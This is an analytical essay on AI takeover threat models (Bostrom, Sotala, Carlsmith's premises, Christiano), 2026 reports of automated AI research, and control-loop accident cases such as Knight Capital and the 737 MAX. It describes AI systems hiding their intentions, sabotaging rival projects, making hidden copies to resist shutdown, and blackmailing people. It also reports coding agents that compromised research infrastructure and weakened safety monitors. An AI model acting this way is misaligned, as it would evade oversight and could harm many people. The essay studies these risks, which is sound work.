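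Covert preparation makes this scenario hard to test. A system that shares our goals and one that is waiting for a chance to act against us would both pass the safety checks, so years of good behavior would be little evidence of which one we had. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to help somewhat, because they should show clumsy forms of deception first, as small children do. But practice at catching clumsy deception would prepare us poorly for deception by a system much cleverer than we are.

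The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputed the first step of the argument. Bostrom reasons that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals, so a large increase in machine intelligence should have at least as great an effect. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Perhaps a superintelligence would be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, clearly more intelligent but not in charge. Carlsmith similarly concedes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice.

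Humans owe much of their power to knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, which may be why bigger brains did so little by themselves. That weakens Bostrom's comparison, but it isn't very reassuring, because an AI system can start with most of that knowledge, which is already written down. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by basing his argument on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, and he says little about intelligence in general.

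A lead also has to be large enough, and somebody has to use it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and could in theory have made itself an unchallengeable world government. Americans seriously discussed their options, but the Soviet Union built its own bomb before the United States had taken control. This may be partly because people hesitate to threaten cities, and nobody should assume that an AI system would hesitate too.

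### Sotala's lower requirements

Sotala argued that catastrophe needs neither superintelligence nor a decisive strategic advantage.

We worry about superintelligence because such a system would by assumption have the abilities needed to take over the world. A system that had those abilities but did everything else badly would be just as dangerous. Sotala calls them crucial capabilities and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. They could emerge anywhere on the path between narrow AI and superintelligence. The level of skill a system needs depends on the defenses it faces. For example, a certain level of skill with pathogens might be catastrophic in a world with poor disease surveillance but manageable in one that can produce vaccines quickly. Sometimes human-level ability is enough, since anyone with the authority to launch a large nuclear arsenal can start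 a world war.

The second change concerns the size of the lead. A system that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would cause a catastrophe without achieving world domination. Sotala therefore introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. "Catastrophic" here means serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. That death toll is ten times the one Saeri and colleagues use for their top category and one-eightieth of the one used in the forecasting tournament.

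Rivalry between systems could make such an attack come early. In Bostrom's story, the system waits until it is nearly sure to win. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of success today but only a 2% chance if it waits a year, because a competitor will probably move first. Then it does best to act today, even though it will almost certainly fail. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many half-capable systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. This scenario is neither a global takeover nor a local catastrophe, because the harm is global but no system ever controls the world.

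Sotala also suggests that a system might not need to break out of confinement. Its owners might release it because their competitors had released theirs, because they trusted it, because they thought confinement was wrong, or because they were dying and had nothing to lose. It might also gain control while still confined, through the advice it gives. If a company's advisory system has never been wrong, no manager wants to be responsible for overruling it. In one of Sotala's examples, Google follows such a system's advice until the company is too powerful for society to stop, while code the system wrote secretly sabotages other AI projects.

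Sotala's revision implies that an AI could cause a catastrophe more easily than Bostrom's account suggests, but not that it could take permanent control more easily. A system with one devastating skill can kill millions of people and still fail to take permanent control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His argument concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, they make and carry out plans, and their plans realistically account for what power over people would do for them. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. The argument does not assume a sudden jump in abilities or a single winner.

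Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is why we can multiply them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
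| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

The second premise could be false if collections of specialised programs can do most of the tasks that seem to require a planning agent. APS systems would then be possible, but there would be little need for them.

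The third premise compares two engineering jobs: building a system that stays within bounds in every situation it will actually meet, and building one that only seems to. Carlsmith thinks that perfect alignment is very hard, especially since current methods select systems for good measured behavior and leave their objectives unknown. But a system doesn't have to be perfect in every imaginable situation, and strong selection against visible power-seeking might help a lot, so he gives the premise a 40% probability.

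Carlsmith uses a story about genetically engineered chimpanzees to explain why people might deploy a system that could turn on them. The chimps are much cleverer than people. In the laboratory, they design vaccines and win elections for clients in return for food and entertainment. Everyone knows they would take power if it got them more food. Then a pandemic starts, and the chimps can produce a vaccine quickly. Some people will use them, and those who refuse will fall behind. The chimps are used in more and more places, until some of them get an opportunity to take power that nobody tested for.

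These numbers are rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Multiplying many steps is also known to bias the result downward, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Six premises at 90% each come to only 53%. To check for this bias, he compressed the argument into three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He admits this is a weak check, because he already had the first answer in mind.

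A catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, so Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate. But the people he discusses the subject with are mostly people who worry about it, which is a reason to lower the estimate.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he did not give new figures for the individual premises. A reader who thinks it is now clear that APS systems are feasible and that companies want them can set the first two premises to 100%. Multiplying by the original figures for the other four premises then gives 9.9%, so progress in AI could account for most of a doubling in the estimate, even without more pessimism about alignment or human responses.

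### From $1 trillion of damage to disempowerment

Carlsmith's fourth premise describes severe harm, and his fifth describes global control. He puts a 40% chance on severe harm leading to global control. His figures therefore imply a 13.5% chance of trillion-dollar failures. People keep control in most of those futures, with an overall chance of 8.1% for severe harm alone and 5.4% for harm that leads to disempowerment.

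A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites estimates of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for the Covid-19 pandemic's cost to the United States alone. Neither event caused anyone to lose the ability to govern the world. On Stix and colleagues' scale, $1 trillion scores 81, well inside the Bounded category.

The damage in the fourth premise is also a total, so many local scenarios could together satisfy it. A thousand unrelated systems that each stole $1 billion would be enough, although no government would be in danger of falling to any of them. To satisfy the fifth premise, the systems would have to do more than cause additional damage of the same kind. They would have to keep what they gained, use it to gain more, and withstand an alarmed world trying to take it back.

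Carlsmith expects the world to try hard to respond to serious failures. Companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or agree on bans that would have seemed impossible before. Nuclear accidents helped to shrink the nuclear power industry in several countries, and people have mostly not pursued human cloning, though they could have. He thinks such responses might well be enough.

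Punishing a system for lying may teach it to tell only the lies developers can't detect. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people would catch, so visible failures may become rarer without the systems becoming safer, which would look like success. Even if careful companies understood the danger, careless ones could press on and force the careful ones to keep up. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote.

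The 40% estimate for the fifth premise would probably be lower if it did not assume the earlier premises. If power-seeking AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then the earlier warnings did not work, which suggests that later ones may not either.

The financial cost of a system's failures is a poor measure of how close it is to gaining control. If covert preparation went as Bostrom describes, there might be no expensive failures before the takeover. Carlsmith also suggests that a misaligned system could behave well long after its deployment, until its odds of success improve. The costly damage in his fourth premise would probably come before disempowerment, but a cautious system could avoid causing it.

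One philosophical objection to the sixth premise is that any sufficiently intelligent system might come to see what is good and pursue it, so losing power to it would be no great loss. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing. If you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, and won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He doesn't claim that humans should keep power forever. Sharing it with AI systems may turn out to be right, but people should make that choice knowingly.

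### Rival systems, harmless goals and human labour

In Bostrom's story, one system is far ahead of everyone else. If progress is more even, many systems will have similar capabilities, and some will be working for people. Those systems could detect a rogue system's purchases, patch the software it was about to attack, and help governments respond. Carlsmith agrees that a future system would face much better defences than those of 2021.

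He denies that a balance of power among AI systems is enough to protect humans. No single person or institution rules the world, but that does not protect chimpanzees from humans. Our safety depends on how many of the strongest systems act in our interests, which depends on whether their faults are independent. If ten companies train ten systems in much the same way, all ten could have the same hidden fault. Systems meant to check one another would then fail in the same way.

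The objection that a system with misaligned goals may not seek power seems harder to answer. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats "some systems will have misaligned goals" and "some of those systems will seek power" as separate claims, and the second does not follow from the first. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had the wrong goal, but power would not have helped it reach that goal. Developers may keep producing errors of this kind, which are annoying and sometimes dangerous but do not involve a system trying to gain control.

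The reply is that the argument needs only some systems, out of very many, to seek power, and that the most useful systems are the ones that pursue distant goals with little supervision. This is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on how future systems turn out. From instrumental convergence we can infer what a far-sighted planner with the wrong goal would have reason to do, but not how often training will produce one. Carlsmith gives the third premise a probability of only 40% for much the same reason, and lowering it to 10% would bring the total to 1.3%.

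People mine the ore, repair the power lines and run the chip factories, so a system that killed them would soon lose its electricity. This is a serious obstacle to a sudden takeover, but less of an obstacle to a gradual one. A system can pay, persuade or blackmail people, or make them promises, and automation makes their work less necessary. Carlsmith expects much more of the world's infrastructure to be automated by the time APS systems exist.

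Until then, people have a great deal of leverage if they know what is happening and act together. Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, doubts that they would. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports his view that a system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut AI down, an ordinary person might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, a government abusing it or a technology company.

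Shutting a system down could also become too destructive. Carlsmith suggests that if it had made enough hidden copies of itself, people might have to switch off the internet or destroy every existing computer. They might prefer to leave it running and try to confine it to a limited domain. He doubts that this would last, since the system would still have reasons to seek more power.

### Automated AI research in 2026

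Bostrom's second stage is the easiest to check, because AI companies can measure how much of their research AI systems do. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026. This meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company announced that it had met this goal. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

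Until June 2026, OpenAI's coding agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In November the company published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The main results, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the shares of research tasks that agents completed without any human help:

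| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to greater ability. In a survey about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

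The agents already do most of the work measured in hours, but people still make nearly all the decisions. According to OpenAI, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up, and high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents produced. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks between January and July needed at least one human intervention. This limits long projects most. If a project had five such tasks in a row and an agent had an independent 35% chance at each, it would finish about one project in 190 unaided. That estimate is too pessimistic, since agents can try again, but it shows why people can remain indispensable even when the success rate doubles in seven months. OpenAI is late in Bostrom's first stage, or perhaps at the edge of the second.

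Some researchers doubt that the second stage will follow soon. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in 2026 that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things, and that none of them amounts to an intelligence explosion. He points to software, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to remain the bottleneck because they will still do the hard-to-formalise work in between. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

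If they are right, Bostrom's version of the argument is seriously weakened, but Carlsmith's also works with slow progress. Slow progress would still make the step from Carlsmith's fourth premise to his fifth less likely, because people would have longer to notice failures and respond.

In July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Nothing prevented it from doing so, which is good evidence that developers can still stop their own systems. In August, the company restricted work on its model Astra because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59%, but OpenAI found that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

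Then in October the company reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes. Carlsmith would look for warnings of this general kind. But an agent might weaken a monitor because it slows the agent's work, so the incident is only weak evidence of power-seeking.

### Christiano's forecast and the sceptics

Christiano began his 2026 Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have about as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk at "something like a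 coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

This takeover most resembles Carlsmith's fifth premise, which had a probability of 5.4% by 2070. Christiano's figure is about nine times as high and covers three years instead of five decades. It is one person's judgement, but he is not a lifelong pessimist. For years he believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The lectures' host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". Hinton's figure is compatible with Christiano's because people could survive a takeover.

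Some people who develop advanced AI share at least part of this worry. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, looks at the same companies and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that their staff were already anxious about AI a year earlier, and that watching thousands of agents work every day has made them more anxious. He recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. The step from that anxiety, and from incidents like those of the summer, to human extinction "feels very religious" to him.

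This explains why alarm might spread in San Francisco even if it were unjustified, and Carlsmith admitted to a similar bias among his own friends. But the alarm could still be right. Christiano said the past three to six months looked roughly like what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. He and Lambert mostly agree about what the agents did, but they disagree about how far an agent that gets out of a test environment is from one that nobody on Earth can stop.

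Narayanan does not expect an intelligence explosion, but says the danger would begin if AI systems ran the whole research process in a closed loop. People would no longer check the work and make decisions along the way, as they do now, and would therefore lose their means of staying in control. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus on this loop rather than on superintelligence or computing power. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

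## How a narrowly designed system can cause serious harm

Narayanan worries about a research process that runs in a closed loop with nobody checking it. Accident engineers also think in terms of loops, though most of the machines they study are far too simple to seek power. Between 2012 and 2019, a stock-trading program, a self-driving test car and an aircraft's trim software together killed 347 people and cost one company $460 million. None could plan strategically, and only the car used AI.

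### Accidents as failures of a control loop

A control loop has a controller that makes decisions, an actuator that carries them out, a process under control, and a sensor that sends measurements back to the controller. In the water company example, the dosing software is the controller, the pump is the actuator, the city's water is the process, and the chlorine gauge is the sensor. The controller needs a fairly accurate picture of the process, called its process model, and a sound rule for choosing actions, called its control algorithm.

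The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when a system leaves the safe limits that a control loop was supposed to enforce, so every accident involves a loss of control. As in Perrow's theory of normal accidents, each part may appear to work as intended.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards in advance. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the system's control loops, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why each might occur.

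Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapted the method to systems that contain AI. Their worked case is hypothetical. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chat messages and flag any plan for a bombing. Human overseers check samples of what it flags and what it ignores, and they can change its instructions or shut it down. The overseers can go wrong in four ways:

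| Unsafe control action | In the chat-monitoring case |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | They leave a faulty agent running |
| Taken when not needed | They update an agent that works and introduce new errors |
| Taken at the wrong time | They withdraw a faulty agent too late |
| Kept up for the wrong time | They withdraw the agent but put it back before it is safe |

The same case shows how a system can escape its overseers' control without having a strategy. Its designers may have specified the wrong objective. An agent built to flag certain phrases may ignore a later instruction to explain its reasons, so the police lose time working out which flags to act on. Tests may miss the problem, as they did with the agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place.

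The inputs may also change. For example, the suspects may adopt new code words that the agent misses, while the overseers still trust it because it did well on the old ones.

Speed is a separate problem. When a system acts faster than people can react, they have to predict what it will do, and Barrett and colleagues expect people's predictions to be poor when the system is complex.

Finally, the overseers may not understand the system well enough to correct it, or may not correct it in time. Adding one keyword to the agent's instructions could change how it treats many other conversations. Testing and approval may also delay a correction for weeks, or the agency may depend on the agent so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off.

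Barrett and colleagues also consider agents that deceive their overseers, but none of these failures requires deception. They leave open whether the method would work for a superintelligence. Accident investigations are needed to show that such failures happen, since an invented case can show only that they are possible.

Each accident below involves two loops. In the inner loop, software controls stock orders, a car or part of an aircraft's tail. In the outer loop, people supervise the software. The harm became serious because both loops failed.

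### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, was conventional software that followed fixed rules to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The fullest official account of the router's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

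The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched it on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

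On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

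Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and others got better ones.

Knight's staff had chances to step in. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of them, naming the router and giving the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any control that could stop the orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new trades came from.

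Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. In STPA terms, their incorrect process model led them to take a control action that made the hazard worse. Knight eventually stopped the orders itself.

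Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised the company for fixing that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. According to Barrett and colleagues, Leveson warns against such narrow fixes because the next accident will probably have a different trigger.

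### The Uber test car, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and laser sensors to identify objects and predict their movements. This AI system could only drive, and only on routes that Uber had already mapped. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

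| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged her to be out of the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between unknown object and vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Made the same predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
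| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The sensors had detected her in time. But whenever the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

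Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator a chance to take over, but no alert told her when it began. After the delay, the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether, not if it could only make one less deadly.

The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as contributing factors.

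Uber also bore some of the blame. People are very bad at watching for faults in a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine gets better. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cars had inward-facing cameras, but the company seldom reviewed the video.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

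Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. It did this by comparing a sensor reading with a threshold and moving part of the tail. Although MCAS was not AI, it is a useful precedent because the people supervising it were trained pilots who were paying attention and trying to correct it.

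On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. The plane's MCAS software relied on that single sensor, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute period. The pilots could bring the nose back up with switches on their control wheels, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS could start again five seconds later. The pilots did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

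On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault and found a way to stop the system. The captain flipped two cutout switches, which disconnected the motor moving the tail. When he turned them back on, the problem returned, so he switched them off for the rest of the flight, and the plane landed safely.

The accident crew faced several confusing warnings. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. When Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, it moved the tail in a simulator but did not reproduce these warnings. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had allowed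 pilots three seconds and that the Lion Air pilots needed longer. Nobody had told them how to respond quickly to a malfunction of this system, according to AP.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. Its crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them to disconnect the motor. This stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down further but didn't undo the nose-down tilt it had already caused, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the motor was evidently reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

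Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, as the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* records.

### Estimating the damage

If a faulty system does damage at a steady rate, we can estimate the total harm with a simple formula:

**harm = damage per minute × minutes until stopped × number of copies**

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute for the router as a whole. To calculate the loss per server, we need to know when the technicians spread the fault from one server to eight. The SEC doesn't give this time, but we can try several. If they did this after 20 minutes, one server ran the faulty code for 20 minutes and eight ran it for 25. That is a total of 220 server-minutes, at a loss of about $2.1 million each.

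| Fault spreads after | Loss per server per minute | Total if it had never spread | Total if Knight had disconnected the first server after five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1.4 million | $64 million | $7 million |
| 20 minutes | $2.1 million | $94 million | $10 million |
| 40 minutes | $5.8 million | $259 million | $29 million |

On these assumptions, the attempted repair cost Knight between $200 million and $400 million, possibly most of its loss. Disconnecting the server within five minutes would have prevented more than 90% of the loss, even if nobody knew what was wrong.

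The estimate is rough because it assumes that all eight servers lost money at the same rate and that the loss was proportional to the number of trades. Large positions are usually harder to sell than small ones without moving the price, so the early losses were probably smaller than estimated, which makes a quick stop even more valuable.

At the average rate, Knight's loss would have reached $1 billion, the property damage figure in California's law, after about 98 minutes, though the company might well have run out of money first. The actual loss scores 59 on Apollo Research's scale, so it counts as only a Deviation, even though it left Knight short of capital.

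The formula works less well for crashes, in which a system may do no damage for months and then kill everyone on board. The time people took to stop the other copies is still useful to know, because any copy running the same software could have made the same mistake. The Lion Air pilots struggled with MCAS for minutes, but other aircraft with the same design kept flying for another 132 days, until the second crash. Uber took its other cars off public roads within a day of its crash.

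### What keeps the harm local

People can limit each term in the formula. Damage per minute depends mostly on what the system has access to. Knight's router could only send stock orders, so it could lose a lot of money but could not cut off electricity. A spending limit that blocked further orders would have restricted it more, and Knight had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of its other trading.

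The number of copies matters most when they share a fault and can all encounter the conditions that trigger it. Installing new software on one server or in one car at a time helps only if someone checks each one before moving to the next. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages over several days, but had no check that would have revealed that it had missed a server.

A working stop shortens the time a faulty system keeps running. It has to act on something the system does not control, as the cutout switches did by disconnecting a motor. People also need to know when to use it. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If people must correctly diagnose the fault before stopping a system that is losing $10 million a minute, they will usually act too late.

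People outside the system can act when its operators fail. The police reached the Tempe crash about four minutes after the emergency call. A state governor could later keep the remaining cars off the road, and the world's aviation regulators could ground the remaining aircraft. They could do this without the failed system's cooperation, which they would need in the global scenario.

These limits are weaker when a fault spreads from one system to another, or when the machines are autonomous weapons. They also do little to reduce severity, since a local accident can still kill everyone on an aircraft.

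### Product failure or loss of control?

A sceptic could say that these were ordinary product failures and that "loss of control" is too grand a name for them. The remedies were certainly ordinary, and nobody needed a theory of machine goals to think of them. A second technician might have noticed the missing code, a second sensor could have exposed the false reading, and a second operator might have been watching the road.

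But control failed even though no machine was seeking power. Knight's staff spent much of 45 minutes trying to stop their own router, and the Lion Air pilots tried to counter MCAS until the plane crashed. Both cases meet Scherer's definition of a local loss of control, but none of the three accidents meets the 2026 international definition, because it covers only general-purpose systems.

The Uber crash is the weakest example, because the operator could have braked at any moment. Barrett and colleagues, following the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people supervising it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it in any meaningful way. The crash fits the passive kind, because the operator had stopped supervising the car and Uber had largely stopped supervising the operator.

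An accident can be both a product failure, which concerns what was defective and who should pay, and a loss of control, which concerns why the harm continued after it started. The case against Knight was mainly about loss of control. Knight broke a rule that requires brokers to have adequate safeguards against mistaken orders, and it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

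The sceptic is right that these accidents are very weak evidence about whether a more capable system would resist its operators. MCAS kept pushing the nose down because it followed a fixed rule, and it would never have tried to disable the cutout switches. The accidents are much better evidence about human supervision, which failed at Knight and on the 737 MAX even though engineers could read the programs' conventional code line by line. An AI system that has learned its behavior from data usually has no such code to consult, so its supervisors may find it harder to work out what has gone wrong.

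## How a local failure could become a global catastrophe

The harm from Knight's router, Uber's test car and MCAS stayed local because people outside the failed system could still step in. A failure could do worldwide harm without any system controlling the world, but it would have to spread faster than people could respond or knock out the services they need to respond.

### Five steps from local to global

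Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from local failure to global catastrophe into an initiating event, propagation, feedback, loss of coordination and failed recovery. A crisis may skip some of these steps or go through several at once. A hypothetical case illustrates what each step requires. An AI program that balances supply and demand on a country's power grid disconnects a third of the lines by mistake.

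The initiating event has to hit something that other services depend on. A small fault in the power grid can matter more than the loss of a factory that nothing else relies on. An attacker or a careless manager could cause the same blackout as a malfunction.

A grid failure spreads to the services that depend on the grid only if they lack a working backup. Phone masts go dead when their batteries run down, and then lorries stop because drivers can't pay for fuel. A hospital with its own generator keeps running. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 study in which Buldyrev and colleagues modelled networks that depend on each other and found that they can be more fragile together than separately. The networks were idealised, so the study can't show whether a particular country's phones would fail.

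A simple calculation shows why small differences in dependence matter so much. If each failed service knocks out R others on average, and R is below 1, a single failure leads to an expected total of

**1 / (1 − R)**

failures, including itself. That gives two failures if R is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and 20 if it is 0.95. If R is above 1, the cascade may continue until it runs out of services to break.

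Feedback begins when later failures make earlier ones harder to repair. With the phones down, repair crews can't find out which lines to fix, so the blackout lasts longer and more phone masts lose power. This raises R during the crisis, perhaps from 0.8 to 1.1. Feedback can also limit the failures. For example, householders may use less electricity, which reduces the load on the lines that still work.

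A country can lose the ability to organise a response while it still has engineers, spare parts and fuel. These are of little use if nobody knows where to send them. This would have to happen in many countries at the same time for the catastrophe to become global, because otherwise the unaffected ones could send help.

By this point, switching off the AI program may achieve nothing, because it made one mistake and the rest of the damage came from flat batteries and empty fuel tanks.

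Failed recovery is a separate requirement, since people might survive, rebuild and keep control of their future. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a sum:

**existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)**

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that humanity still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment if C happens. The last term covers humanity reaching one of those outcomes without C, for instance by slowly losing its influence.

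They don't estimate any of these values, but invented ones show how the sum works. If P(C) is 10%, Q is 95% and the last term is 1%, the total risk is 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. If better safeguards then cut P(C) to 4%, mostly by preventing disasters that people would have recovered from anyway, Q might fall to 90%. Even with this lower Q, the catastrophe term would fall from 0.5% to 0.4%, and the total risk would fall to 1.4%.

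### Why many systems could fail at once

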